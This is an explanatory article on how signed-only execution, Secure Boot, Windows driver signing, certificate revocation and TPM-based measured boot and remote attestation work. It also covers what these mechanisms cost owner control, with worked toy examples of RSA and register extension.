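# Signed software and trusted execution as a defence against unauthorised programs, and what they cost open computing

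## What does it mean for a computer to run only signed programs?

An ordinary desktop computer runs whatever program its user opens, and that program can then read, change or delete anything the user can. Under a signed-only policy, the machine blocks any program that lacks an accepted cryptographic signature. iPhones and game consoles work roughly this way, and most recent PCs have a feature called Secure Boot that can apply the rule to the software that starts them up. A companion technique, remote attestation, lets one machine prove to another which software it has loaded. Security engineers value both techniques as defences against malicious software, but critics object that they can put someone other than the owner in charge of the machine.

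An ordinary operating system cannot distinguish actions a user intended from those the user did not, as Bishop (1991) pointed out in *An Overview of Computer Viruses in a Research Environment*. A malicious program therefore doesn't need to break in, because once someone runs it, it can do whatever that person is allowed to do. In 1983 Fred Cohen tested this by offering an infected program to the users of a Unix machine through its bulletin board. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, reported five such attacks, designed not to rely on any bug. Each gave the attacker all rights on the system in under an hour, the fastest in under five minutes. Four years after Cohen's tests, Tom Duff placed 48 infected programs on a busy Unix machine, again without violating any security mechanism. According to Bishop, the virus spread to 46 systems and 466 files within eight days.

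### Hashes, keys and lists

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Morar and Chess (2000), in *Can Cryptography Prevent Computer Viruses?*, gave typical lengths of 16 to 128 bits; 256 bits is common now. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so a computer can store only the hash and use it later to check whether the file is the same.

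Signatures need a key pair as well. The holder keeps the private key secret but can give the public key to anyone, because knowing it does not help in working out the private one. To sign a program, the publisher computes the program's hash and transforms it with the private key. The result is the digital signature, which is distributed with the program. The receiving computer hashes the program itself and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash. If someone has changed even one byte of the program, the check fails, and they would need the private key to make a new signature that passes.

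All this assumes that the computer holds the right public key. Bishop described an attack in which a malicious site alters a program in transit, signs the altered version with its own key, and supplies the matching public key when the recipient asks for the publisher's. The altered program then passes every check. The usual remedy is a certificate, a short statement signed by a third party that a public key belongs to a particular person or company. But the computer then needs the third party's key, and perhaps a certificate for that one too. The chain has to end at a key or a piece of hardware that nothing else checks, called the root of trust.

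After checking a program, the computer can use a blocklist or an allowlist to decide whether to run it. A blocklist names the programs the computer refuses to run, and everything else is allowed. Traditional antivirus software works this way, searching files for pieces of known viruses. An allowlist names the only programs the computer may run. *Executable Allowlisting*, an entry in a catalogue of defences from the American research organisation MITRE, describes the simplest version, in which the computer hashes each new program before loading it and looks up the hash in a database of allowed software.

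Keeping such a database is a lot of work. Morar and Chess knew of two products, from Symantec and F-Secure, that blocked any macro (a small program inside an Office document) whose hash was not on an approved list. They thought this "should provide very complete protection" against macro viruses, but neither product seemed to have sold well, and they suspected that the work of maintaining the lists was one reason. Signatures reduce this work because the list can name signers instead of files, so one entry covers everything a publisher signs, including future programs.

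### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

It would be simpler to inspect each program and refuse only the harmful ones. Cohen proved that no inspection can do this without error, even for the single kind of harm that defines a virus. A virus, by his definition, infects other programs: it changes them so that they carry a copy of it, possibly an altered one. The proof runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program at all, D stops after a finite time and answers correctly either "virus" or "not a virus".
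2. Write a program, C, that begins by running D on C itself.
3. Write the rest of C so that it does the opposite of what D predicts. If D answers "virus", C infects nothing. If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program.
4. In the first case C never infects anything, so it is not a virus and D was wrong. In the second case C is a virus, and D was wrong again.
5. A perfect detector would have to be right about C. So there is no perfect detector.

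Alan Turing had used the same technique in 1936 to show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Cohen also showed that no procedure can always tell whether two mutated forms of a virus are equivalent, and that watching what a program does can't always reveal whether it is a virus. His example was a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is doing legitimate work but fits the definition of a virus, and whether it does this on a given occasion depends on its input.

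The theorem rules out only a detector that is never wrong, so detectors that are usually right remain possible. Cohen noted that a defender can design a scheme to catch any particular virus, but an attacker can then write a virus that evades it. Antivirus companies have faced this cycle ever since. Cohen's sample virus, for example, marked infected files with the line 1234567. A scanner could stop it by looking for that line, until the attacker changed the line to 123456.

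Cohen also noted that a defender might accept false alarms in order to catch more viruses. An allowlist takes this trade-off to the extreme by blocking every program that is not on it, most of them harmless. In exchange, the computer never has to work out what an unknown program would do. It can always determine, and quickly, whether a hash is on a list or a signature matches a key. Cohen's theorem does not prevent this kind of authentication, because it checks where a program came from rather than what it will do.

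The only provably safe policy Cohen could find was isolation, in which users share no programs at all, and he thought it unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from the work of others. Signing is a compromise that lets programs circulate, but only from sources that somebody has approved.

### The first proposals

Maria Pozzo and Terence Gray published such a scheme, built on the distributed operating system LOCUS, in 1986 and 1987. In Bishop's account, it gave each program a credibility rating according to its origin, from 0 for an unsigned program up to a maximum for one that was signed and had a formal proof of correctness. Each user had a risk level, which started at the highest rating and which the user could lower. To run a program rated below that level, the user had to type a special command, "run-untrusted". The user therefore made the final decision about what ran, which many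 later systems do not allow.

Other designs of the period made the same distinction without relying on signatures. Boebert and Kain proposed that the machine should treat a newly compiled program as data, and refuse to execute it, until a sequence of auditable steps changed its type to "executable". After that, nobody could modify it. A virus has to treat programs as data when it infects them and as instructions when it runs, and the design prevented a program from being both at once.

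Davida, Desmedt and Matt presented the idea at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main academic security conferences, in *Defending Systems against Viruses through Cryptographic Authentication* (1989). Bishop cites their paper for a design that checks every instruction, rather than one signature for the whole program. An earlier design by Joseph and Avizienis split a program into short runs of instructions, stored an encrypted checksum for each run, and used a second processor to compare checksums as the program executed. Checking a program while it runs could catch changes made after loading, which a check at the start cannot.

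Bishop's survey also identified weaknesses in signature schemes, most of which still apply. All the schemes depended on the program being clean when its publisher signed it, and on the signing key staying secret, since a virus with access to the key could rewrite a program and sign it again. The checking software could itself be infected and fail to report tampering. Computing the signatures also took time, which was a serious problem on the machines of 1991. Van Doorn and colleagues (2001), in *Design and Implementation of Signed Executables for Linux*, reduced this delay to almost nothing by having the system record which files had already passed.

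The assumption that a program is clean when it is signed is harder to satisfy than it looks. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, modified a compiler so that it inserted a secret password whenever it compiled the system's login program, and copied this behaviour into any new version of itself that it compiled. He then restored the compiler's original source code, so anyone who read it would have found nothing wrong, and a conscientious publisher could have signed the compiled program in good faith.

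### What a signature shows

A signature shows a program's origin and integrity, but not that the program behaves well. In the code-signing patent *Code certification for network transmission* (Atkinson, Contorer and Price, 1999), a signature assures the recipient only of the publisher's identity and that nobody has modified the file since. Matthew Garrett, a Linux security developer, described the assurance more carefully in a talk reported in *Signing programs for Linux* (Edge, 2017), saying that whoever controls the key signed the program at some point. A thief who controls the key can make equally valid signatures, and a signature may date from before anyone discovered that the program was dangerous.

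Morar and Chess observed that a single mistake by a trusted signer can put a malicious program into circulation with a valid signature. The remedy is revocation, which means withdrawing trust from something a computer used to accept. Revoking a single file by its hash does little damage, but if the system can revoke only the key, it stops accepting every program the publisher signed with that key, and the publisher has to sign and distribute them all again.

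A signed program may be faulty without being malicious or infected. Catuogno and Visconti (2004), in *An Architecture for Kernel-Level Verification of Executables at Run Time*, modified the kernel, the core of the operating system, to refuse unsigned programs. They stated that this did nothing about bugs in signed ones. An intruder who sends a carefully malformed message to a flawed network program can still take it over and gain full control of the machine.

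After breaking in, an intruder normally replaces the system's own commands with doctored copies that leave the intruder's files and running programs out of listings and keep the hidden access working after a restart. The modified kernel does not run these copies because they have no valid signature. The intruder therefore has to begin again after a restart, and until then the administrator's tools still report accurately. Catuogno and Visconti called this reducing a strong intrusion to a weak one. Apvrille, Gordon and colleagues (2004) described much the same limit for *DigSig*, another Linux system, where a malicious program can still be written to the disk but cannot execute. These gains depend on the kernel having been sound when the machine started.

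The value of a signed-only policy also depends on who chooses the signers, and this choice raises two problems that better cryptography would not solve. Morar and Chess doubted that users would choose well, because people almost always trust a stranger when a dialog box's only other option is to abandon what they are doing. Administrators would therefore want to control the list, but if they accepted only a few signers, those few would become a bottleneck for everyone who writes software.

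### Enforcement and attestation

Everything so far concerns enforcement, in which the machine checks a program and refuses to run it if the check fails. Attestation is a separate tool. The machine reports what it has loaded, and a relying party, such as a bank, an online game operator or a customer renting a cloud server, decides what to do about it.

Enforcement and attestation can exist separately. Suppose an owner alters the operating system on a laptop. If the laptop enforces a signed-only policy from startup, the altered system does not load. If the laptop only attests, the altered system loads and works as the owner intended, but a bank that requests a report receives a hash it does not recognise and may decline the connection. The owner can still be shut out of a service even though the laptop blocks nothing, which is why critics of trusted computing, the industry's name for this family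 of techniques, object to attestation as well as enforcement.

A report on a device's software is of little use if that software can falsify it. Catuogno and Visconti discussed an early technique related to attestation, in which a server requests hashes of randomly chosen parts of a remote device's memory and a summary of its processor state, then compares them with what an untampered device would return. The method requires predicting the device's contents and behaviour quite exactly, and they judged that an ordinary internet server would not meet its assumptions. Modern remote attestation relies on hardware instead. On PCs, a security processor called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores a record of what the machine loaded as it started and signs reports of that record with a key that the operating system cannot read.

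The main dates in the spread of both tools are these:

- **1999:** Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft form the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance.
- **2001:** Microsoft releases the Xbox console.
- **2003:** The Trusted Computing Group succeeds the alliance.
- **2007:** Apple releases the iPhone.
- **2008:** Apple opens the App Store.
- **2012:** Microsoft releases Windows 8, and PCs certified for it ship with Secure Boot.
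- **2021:** Microsoft releases Windows 11, which lists a TPM among its requirements.

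## How does a computer check a program and refuse the rest?

Suppose a small company has written a photo editor for Windows and wants its customers' computers to accept it as genuine. The company's part of the work happens once, straight after the build:

1. A compiler turns the source code into a program file. A signing tool computes the hash of that file, leaving out the space where the signature will go.
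2. The tool passes the hash to the device that holds the company's private key, usually a USB token or a secure module in a data centre. The device returns a signature without ever releasing the key.
3. The tool attaches the signature to the file, together with the company's certificate and the certificate of the authority that issued it.
4. The tool sends a hash of the signature to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. The tool attaches this as well.

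The timestamp is needed because code-signing certificates last only a year or so, and people keep programs for much longer. It shows that the company signed the editor while the company's certificate was still valid, so a computer can go on accepting the file after the certificate expires.

When a customer opens the editor, a computer with a signed-only policy does the following before the program's first instruction runs:

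1. It hashes the file and compares the result with the hash recorded in the signature block.
2. It uses the public key in the company's certificate to check the signature on that block.
3. It follows the certificates upwards, checking the signature on each, until it reaches a root certificate that it already holds.
4. It checks that the company's certificate was valid at the time in the timestamp, and that nobody has revoked any certificate in the chain.
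5. It looks for the signer on its allowlist.

If any step fails, the operating system returns an error and the program doesn't start. Some systems keep checking after a program starts. An iPhone app's signature covers a list of hashes, one for each page (a block of a few thousand bytes) of the program, and the kernel checks each page as it loads into memory.

### A single changed byte

The hash function SHA-256, which most code signing uses, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a 256-bit number that begins d7a8fbb3 in hexadecimal. Changing "dog" to "cog" alters only one byte of the sentence, but the hash changes throughout and now begins e4c4d8f3.

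Most signed programs use the RSA signature scheme, which can be shown with small numbers. The company picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, n = 33, along with a public exponent, e = 3. Its private exponent is d = 7, because e × d has to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Suppose the editor's hash is 4. The company computes 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A customer's computer raises 16 to the power 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is good.

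If someone changes one byte of the editor and its hash becomes 5, the signature still yields 4, so the check fails. In a real file, the computer finds the mismatch at step 1 of the launch check, before it does any arithmetic with keys, because the signature block contains the original hash. Real keys are far longer, commonly 2,048 bits, and the signing tool pads the hash to the length of the key.

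The attacker can try to make the altered file pass these checks. If they write the new hash into the signature block, the file passes step 1 but fails step 2, because the company's signature covers the old hash. If they sign the altered file with a different key, it passes both steps but fails step 3, unless a recognised authority has certified that key. An attacker who buys a genuine certificate, perhaps through a shell company, can get the file as far as step 5, where a policy that accepts every certified publisher will let it run.

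The attacker can also delete the signature. A machine that runs only signed programs will refuse the file, but an ordinary Windows PC treats it like any other unsigned program and may run it after a warning. So the protection depends at least as much on how the machine treats unsigned programs as on the signature.

### The boot chain

All of this relies on an unaltered kernel, so another program has to check the kernel before it starts, and something else has to check that program.

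On a PC, the sequence begins with the firmware, software on the motherboard that runs when the power comes on. Many recent machines check the firmware against a key fingerprint that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the hardware, which is their root of trust. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), the firmware then verifies its own add-on modules, including option ROMs (small programs stored on add-in cards such as graphics cards). Finally, it verifies the bootloader, which finds and starts the operating system. The bootloader then verifies and loads the Windows kernel.

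The kernel in turn checks drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as printers and network cards. Many drivers run with the kernel's own powers, so a malicious one could switch off any later check. On an iPhone the kernel also checks applications, the last link in the chain, but on most PCs the mandatory checks stop at the drivers.

Secure Boot governs the early part of this sequence with four stores of keys and hashes in the firmware:

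- The platform key (PK) normally belongs to the PC's manufacturer. It authorises changes to the key exchange keys.
- The key exchange keys (KEK) authorise changes to the two lists below. Most PCs hold one from Microsoft, and some hold others from the manufacturer.
- The allowed list (DB) contains the certificates and hashes of software that may run before the operating system starts.
- The forbidden list (DBX) contains revoked certificates and hashes. It overrides the allowed list.

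Anyone who holds a key exchange key can change both lists, which is how Microsoft can revoke a dangerous bootloader on PCs from many manufacturers at once. Microsoft does not hold the platform keys, and the security company Eclypsium names Lenovo, Dell, HP and Supermicro among the manufacturers that own theirs. Many PCs also let their owners replace these keys.

Most new PCs trust Microsoft's certificates but not those of any Linux distribution (a packaged version of Linux, such as Ubuntu or Fedora). Having Microsoft sign every new bootloader and kernel would be impractical because distributions update them so often, so distributions use a small program called shim. Each distribution builds its own certificate into a copy of shim and submits that copy to Microsoft for signing. The firmware checks shim against Microsoft's certificate, and shim checks the main bootloader and the kernel against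 the distribution's.

Shim changes rarely, so the distribution can update everything that loads after it without asking Microsoft. Linux still depends on Microsoft's signature for the first step of booting, and any signed copy of shim that contains a flaw could let attackers in.

### The certificates that expired in 2026

Windows PCs had carried the same Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot arrived with Windows 8. Those certificates dated from 2011, and Microsoft listed these expiry dates and replacements:

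| 2011 certificate | Expired | What Microsoft signs with it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Other companies' bootloaders, including shim, and option ROMs | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 for bootloaders; Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 for option ROMs |
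| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | The Windows bootloader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

A PC with expired Secure Boot certificates still starts. Firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks a bootloader, partly because it can't rely on the PC's clock. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC without the new certificates starts and installs ordinary Windows updates as before, but it can no longer receive updates to the Windows bootloader, new entries on the forbidden list or fixes for newly discovered flaws in the startup process. Eclypsium explained that the existing chain of trust still works but can no longer be updated through Windows Update.

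Such a PC gradually becomes less secure. It still blocks the bootloaders that Microsoft had already revoked, but it keeps accepting any that are later found to be dangerous. Linux users may have a more immediate problem, because firmware that holds only the 2011 certificate will not accept a new shim signed only under the 2023 one.

Most personal PCs were due to receive the new certificates automatically. Some needed new firmware from their manufacturer first, and Microsoft warned that manufacturers might offer it only for models they still supported. Microsoft also advised against turning off Secure Boot to get round the problem, because that would remove the remaining protection.

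Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party software covered both bootloaders and option ROMs, so a PC that needed to trust its graphics card's software also had to trust every third-party bootloader Microsoft had signed. The replacement uses separate certificates, so an administrator can trust the card's software without trusting those bootloaders.

### What each platform requires

The major platforms use much the same cryptography but quite different rules. The table shows their usual settings at the end of 2026.

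| Platform | What needs a signature | Who signs | Can the owner override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Everything, from startup code to apps | Apple, or a developer with a certificate from Apple | No. Owners can install apps they have written, but only with a certificate from Apple |
| Mac | System software and, by default, apps downloaded from the internet | Apple for the system; for apps, a developer with an Apple certificate, after an automated scan by Apple | Yes. Owners can approve a blocked app in the settings, and can lower startup security to run another operating system |
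| Android | System software and every app | The phone's maker for the system; for apps, any key the developer has generated | Partly. Owners can allow sideloading, but the maker decides whether they can replace the system |
| Windows 11 | Startup software and kernel drivers, but not ordinary applications | Microsoft, for Windows, new drivers and other companies' bootloaders | Yes. An administrator can turn off Secure Boot and the 2026 driver rule |
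| Typical Linux distribution | With Secure Boot on, the bootloader, kernel and drivers; also packages from the distribution, at installation | Microsoft for shim; the distribution for the rest | Yes. Owners can turn off Secure Boot, add a key of their own or run unsigned programs |

Android uses app signatures differently from Apple. Developers can create a key in seconds without telling anyone who they are, so the signature on a new app proves almost nothing about its origin. Once the app is installed, however, the phone refuses any update that isn't signed with the same key. Google has announced that it will also require developers to verify their identity, which would bring Android closer to Apple's model.

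Linux distributions instead check signatures when software is installed. The installation tool, called the package manager, verifies what it downloads from the distribution. After that, the kernel runs any file that has permission to execute, so a user can compile a program and run it at once. The Linux kernel has a feature that can refuse unsigned files at launch, much as DigSig did, but general-purpose distributions leave it off.

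In the European Union, iPhone owners can install app stores other than Apple's, but Apple still checks and signs the apps those stores carry.

### How far Windows has moved towards signed-only

Of these platforms, Windows changed its rules the most in 2026. In February, Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) announced Windows Baseline Security Mode, under which "only properly signed apps, services and drivers are allowed to run" by default. (Services are programs that run in the background.) Users and administrators would be able to exempt particular apps, and developers would be able to check whether the protection was on and whether their app was exempt. Microsoft promised that people would still be free to install any app. It said it would introduce the mode in phases but gave no dates.

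In the early 2000s Microsoft began letting outside certificate authorities issue certificates to driver publishers, under what it called the cross-signed programme. The publishers kept their own private keys, and nobody tested their drivers. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, acknowledged that some of those keys had been stolen. Microsoft closed the programme in 2021 and all its certificates have since expired, but Windows continued to trust many of the drivers signed with them.

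The April 2026 update ended that trust by default on recent versions of Windows 11 and on Windows Server 2025. A driver now has to go through Microsoft's programme, in which Microsoft checks the publisher's identity, scans the driver for malware, requires compatibility tests and then signs it. Windows still accepts reputable older drivers on an allowlist, which Microsoft compiled from two years of records of the drivers Windows machines had loaded.

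The rule takes effect on each machine separately, after an evaluation period in which Windows records the drivers it would have blocked but still loads them. Waxman set the minimum at 100 hours of use and three restarts, or two restarts on a server. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* has since raised the hours to 250. If the machine loads a forbidden driver during that time, both counts go back to zero. A PC that regularly uses an old, unapproved driver may therefore never start blocking it. This avoids breaking people's equipment but leaves the PCs with the riskiest drivers unprotected.

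Administrators can switch the rule off. Since July 2026 this has taken one command and a restart. Before then, they had to turn off Secure Boot temporarily and delete the policy files by hand. Microsoft gives ordinary users no way to exempt a single driver. An organisation can approve its own private drivers, but Waxman explained that it has to sign the policy with a platform key or key exchange key already on the device, and few individual owners control such a key.

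Windows also has a feature called memory integrity, which moves the check on drivers into a small environment that the processor's virtualisation hardware isolates from the rest of the system. An attacker who has taken over the main kernel then can't simply approve more kernel code. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Windows memory integrity switches on automatically for eligible devices in October 2026* that Microsoft planned to turn the feature on through regular updates from October 2026. Windows would first assess each PC's hardware, compatibility and performance, and would leave the feature off if a user or administrator had already disabled it.

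The rule for applications has not shipped. On 17 November, Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) described the first completed phase of the February plan, a yes-or-no status that shows whether a PC has eight protections switched on. The eight are a security processor, Secure Boot, virtualisation-based isolation, memory integrity, signed drivers, Windows-certified drivers, a block on known vulnerable drivers and a restriction on debugging the kernel. None of them stops an unsigned application. The status was in preview, with general release due in 2027, and the November edition of Microsoft's *Windows news you can use* (2026), published on 1 December, still listed it as a preview.

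So an ordinary Windows 11 PC at the start of December 2026 would still run an unsigned photo editor. The closest thing to the February promise is Smart App Control, an existing feature that checks each new program with Microsoft's cloud service. If that check is inconclusive, Smart App Control blocks the program unless it has a valid signature. The feature isn't active on every PC, and users can turn it off.

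### Why revocation is slow

A computer also has to check whether the certificate behind a signature has been revoked. The certificate authority can publish a list of revoked certificates or answer queries about individual ones, and the maker of an operating system or browser can send out its own blocklist. For code signing, the authority can also choose the date from which a revocation applies. Programs with an earlier timestamp continue to run, so a publisher that loses its key in June doesn't have to replace everything it signed before then. If the date is too late, malware signed before it also stays valid.

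A case from October 2026 shows how long the process can take even when the most important companies act fast. eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had used weak private keys for eight of its intermediate certificates, which link its root certificate to its customers' certificates. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reported that one key, which should have been a random 384-bit number, was the number four.

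Keys of this length belong to elliptic-curve schemes, which compute the public key by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself as many times as the private key specifies. Finding the private key from the public key is infeasible if the private key is large and random, but anyone can find a private key of four by trying the first few numbers. Wayne, who first reported the keys, proved that they were compromised by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with all eight.

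*CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (Kumar, 2026) reported that, according to India's cybersecurity agency, six of the eight certificates were for websites and two were for code signing. An attacker with the key to either code-signing certificate could have issued a certificate in any company's name and used it to sign malware. The malware would have passed the first four steps of the launch check on any computer that trusted eMudhra for code signing.

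According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), Wayne reported the keys on 17 October, and Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates the same day, followed by Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. All four can send revocations straight to their users. Many other programs never check revocation information, so their developers had to release new versions. The October edition of Microsoft's *Windows news you can use* (2026) told administrators to check disconnected machines, which would not have received the change, and to replace any certificates that depended on the removed ones.

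Three days is quick, but iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that the certificates had been public for about 18 months before anyone noticed.

Revoking startup software is harder still. Firmware usually has no internet connection when it checks a bootloader, so it relies on the forbidden list already stored on the PC. The space for that list is typically only about 32 kilobytes, and in 2020 the revocations for a single flaw in a common Linux bootloader used roughly a third of it. Shim's developers responded by giving each component a generation number, so raising the minimum number revokes every older version at once.

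If Microsoft revokes a flawed bootloader before a PC has received the replacement, the PC won't start, and neither will recovery disks that contain the old version. Microsoft therefore has reason to wait, sometimes for a long time, and attackers can keep using the bootloader in the meantime.

### How strong are the signatures?

The eMudhra keys failed because somebody generated them badly, not because of a flaw in the scheme's mathematics. A method that recovers well-made private keys would be a more general threat. For RSA, that means finding the two primes whose product is the public number n. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private exponent, but nobody knows a practical way to do this for a 2,048-bit number on today's computers.

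Researchers have factored shorter numbers. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number from a published set of RSA challenges. The work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years.

The team used the number field sieve, the best known factoring method for ordinary computers. Its work grows roughly as exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)), where n is the number to be factored and ln is the natural logarithm. A 1,024-bit number therefore takes about 200 times as much work as an 829-bit one. A government or a large company might manage that, and standards agencies have long advised against 1,024-bit keys. A 2,048-bit number takes about 200 billion times as much work as the 829-bit one. The formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests that adding more processors of the present kind won't make 2,048-bit keys breakable.

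A large enough quantum computer would break these signatures. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors numbers efficiently, and a version of it also breaks elliptic-curve signatures. Nobody has yet shown a machine big enough to run it on the keys now in use. The American standards agency NIST has nevertheless approved replacement schemes. Its main one for signatures, ML-DSA, relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

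Microsoft plans to move its own signatures on Windows to 3,072-bit RSA with the longer hash SHA-384 by the end of 2026, and to post-quantum signatures by default in 2027, with allowances for older systems (*Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing*, 2026). Organisations that issue their own certificates can already experiment with post-quantum signatures. In *Microsoft AD CS Adds Post-Quantum Cryptography Support with ML-DSA*, Hicks found that early tests of code signing with Microsoft's certificate server went well, but support for encrypted connections was still limited.

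Cryptographers have studied lattice schemes such as ML-DSA for less time than RSA, and someone may yet find a better attack on them. When NIST approved ML-DSA in August 2024, it therefore also approved a backup, SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions but has signatures several times larger. ML-DSA may itself need replacing, which is a good reason to make the next change of scheme easier than this one.

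Replacement is not easy at present. When Microsoft tested the change, some applications rejected Windows files that Windows accepted, because their developers had hard-coded the name of a particular Microsoft certificate or required a 2,048-bit key or a SHA-256 hash. Firmware also has little room for larger signatures, and an ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for 2,048-bit RSA.

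If a signature scheme broke before its replacement was in place, an attacker could work out a publisher's private key from the public key in its certificate, then sign malware with a valid signature from Microsoft or Apple. Revocation would help very little, because a computer can't tell a forged signature from a real one, and timestamps from a service that used the same scheme would be just as easy to forge. Software updates rely on signatures too, so an attacker could disguise malware as the update meant to fix the problem.

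Something similar happened on a small scale with Flame, spyware discovered in 2012. The old hash function MD5 has a weakness that lets attackers create two different files with the same hash. Flame's makers used it to obtain a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft, and Flame then spread by posing as a Windows update. Microsoft could revoke the certificates and stop accepting the weak hash. A device whose root of trust is an RSA key fixed permanently in its hardware can't be fixed this way, because no update can change that key.

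## How does a machine prove to another what it is running?

An attestation is worthless if the machine's software can falsify it. Before running the next piece of startup software, each piece therefore records it in a place that later software can't rewrite.

### Measured boot and the TPM

On a PC that place is a set of registers in the TPM. Software can read a register but can't write a value of its choice into it. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register, which means joining the old value to a new hash, hashing the pair and storing the result:

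new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ means writing one value after the other, and the measurement is the hash of the software that is about to run. The firmware company 3mdeb (2020) published a script that repeats this calculation outside the TPM so developers can find mistakes in their records. Extending and resetting are the only ways to change a register, and the registers that record startup should reset only when the machine restarts.

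Measured boot applies this rule from the first code that runs, a small block that the manufacturer has made hard to alter. This code hashes the main firmware, extends a register with the hash and then runs the firmware. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, and the bootloader for the kernel. If the three hashes are m1, m2 and m3, a register that started at zero ends up holding H(H(H(0 ‖ m1) ‖ m2) ‖ m3). A real PC spreads the measurements over several registers, but extends each register in the same way.

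A toy hash function can illustrate the steps. It joins a pair of two-digit numbers end to end, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the firmware's hash is 41, the kernel's is 62, and the bootloader's is 17, or 58 if someone has altered the bootloader.

| Register after measuring | Clean machine | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 0041 leaves 41 | 0041 leaves 41 |
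| Bootloader | 4117 leaves 43 | 4158 leaves 84 |
| Kernel | 4362 leaves 94 | 8462 leaves 23 |

The altered bootloader can record a false measurement of the kernel, because it takes that measurement itself. But it can't erase the 58, which the firmware recorded before the bootloader started. To hide the change, it would have to find a measurement that turns 84 into 43. This is easy with the toy function, where 82 works because 8482 leaves 43. With SHA-256, the bootloader would need an input that produces one particular value out of 2^256, and nobody knows a practical way to find such an input.

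The weak point is the first block of code, which is part of the root of trust because nothing measures it. The TPM accepts whatever hashes it receives, so an attacker who controls that block can send it the hashes of clean software while loading something else.

The final register value doesn't identify any software by itself, so the machine also keeps an event log, a list of every measurement in order. The log can be kept in ordinary memory because, if malware edits it, the logged measurements will no longer produce the value in the register.

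Measured boot doesn't block anything, but the machine's own TPM can use the record to release a secret only when the registers hold chosen values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can protect its key this way, which is why users sometimes have to enter a recovery key after a firmware change.

A TPM can run as software in a protected part of an Arm processor rather than as a separate chip. Trusted Firmware-A's *Interaction between Measured Boot and an fTPM (PoC)* gives instructions for combining this kind of TPM with measured boot.

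### The attestation exchange

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the usual names for the parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published their document in 2023 for information rather than as a formal standard. The attester is the machine that reports on itself, the verifier judges the report, and the relying party acts on that judgement. A bank could run its own verifier or use someone else's. With a laptop as the attester, the exchange goes like this:

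1. The verifier sends the laptop a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The laptop passes the nonce to its TPM, which signs it together with the current register values. Engineers call this signed statement a quote.
3. The laptop returns the quote, the event log and the certificate for the TPM's signing key.
4. The verifier checks the nonce and the signature, then follows the certificates up to a root it trusts, normally the TPM manufacturer's.
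5. It recalculates the registers from the event log and compares the logged hashes with the ones it expects. The makers of the hardware and software usually supply the expected hashes.
6. It sends a signed result to the bank, which decides whether to allow the connection, limit it or refuse it.

Anyone can write a program that imitates a TPM and signs made-up register values, but no manufacturer will have certified the program's key. Malware on the laptop can't get the real TPM to sign made-up values either, because the TPM uses its attestation key only to sign statements it has generated itself.

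Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a small version of the exchange. An unmodified machine passed when it answered a new nonce. When Sokolov changed one measurement, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched the expected value. The first quote failed the nonce check when replayed in answer to a new nonce. Sokolov used a software imitation of a TPM, so the experiment tested the protocol's logic, not the security of any hardware.

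A compromised laptop could still pass the check by forwarding the bank's nonce to a clean machine and sending back that machine's quote. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's trusted execution technology, describes a defence that also works on other platforms. The attested software creates a key pair for the encrypted connection, and the hardware includes a hash of the public key in the report it signs. If the private key never leaves that software, the relying party knows that the connection ends inside the machine that made the report.

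The messages can also take different routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the laptop sends its evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the laptop sends its evidence to the verifier first and can then present the signed result to any number of relying parties. Microsoft's older Device Health Attestation works much like the passport model. The PC sends its boot data to an attestation service, stores the encrypted reply and uses it when an employer's management server requests information about the machine. The passport model reveals less about the device to relying parties, but the result may be out of date by the time the device presents it.

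### Attesting without identifying the machine

Each TPM has its own certified key. If a bank, a shop and a game all received quotes signed with that key, they could compare records and recognise the same PC. An early remedy was a trusted authority that checked the TPM's permanent key and then certified a fresh signing key for each service. This stopped the services from linking their records, but the authority could still link them.

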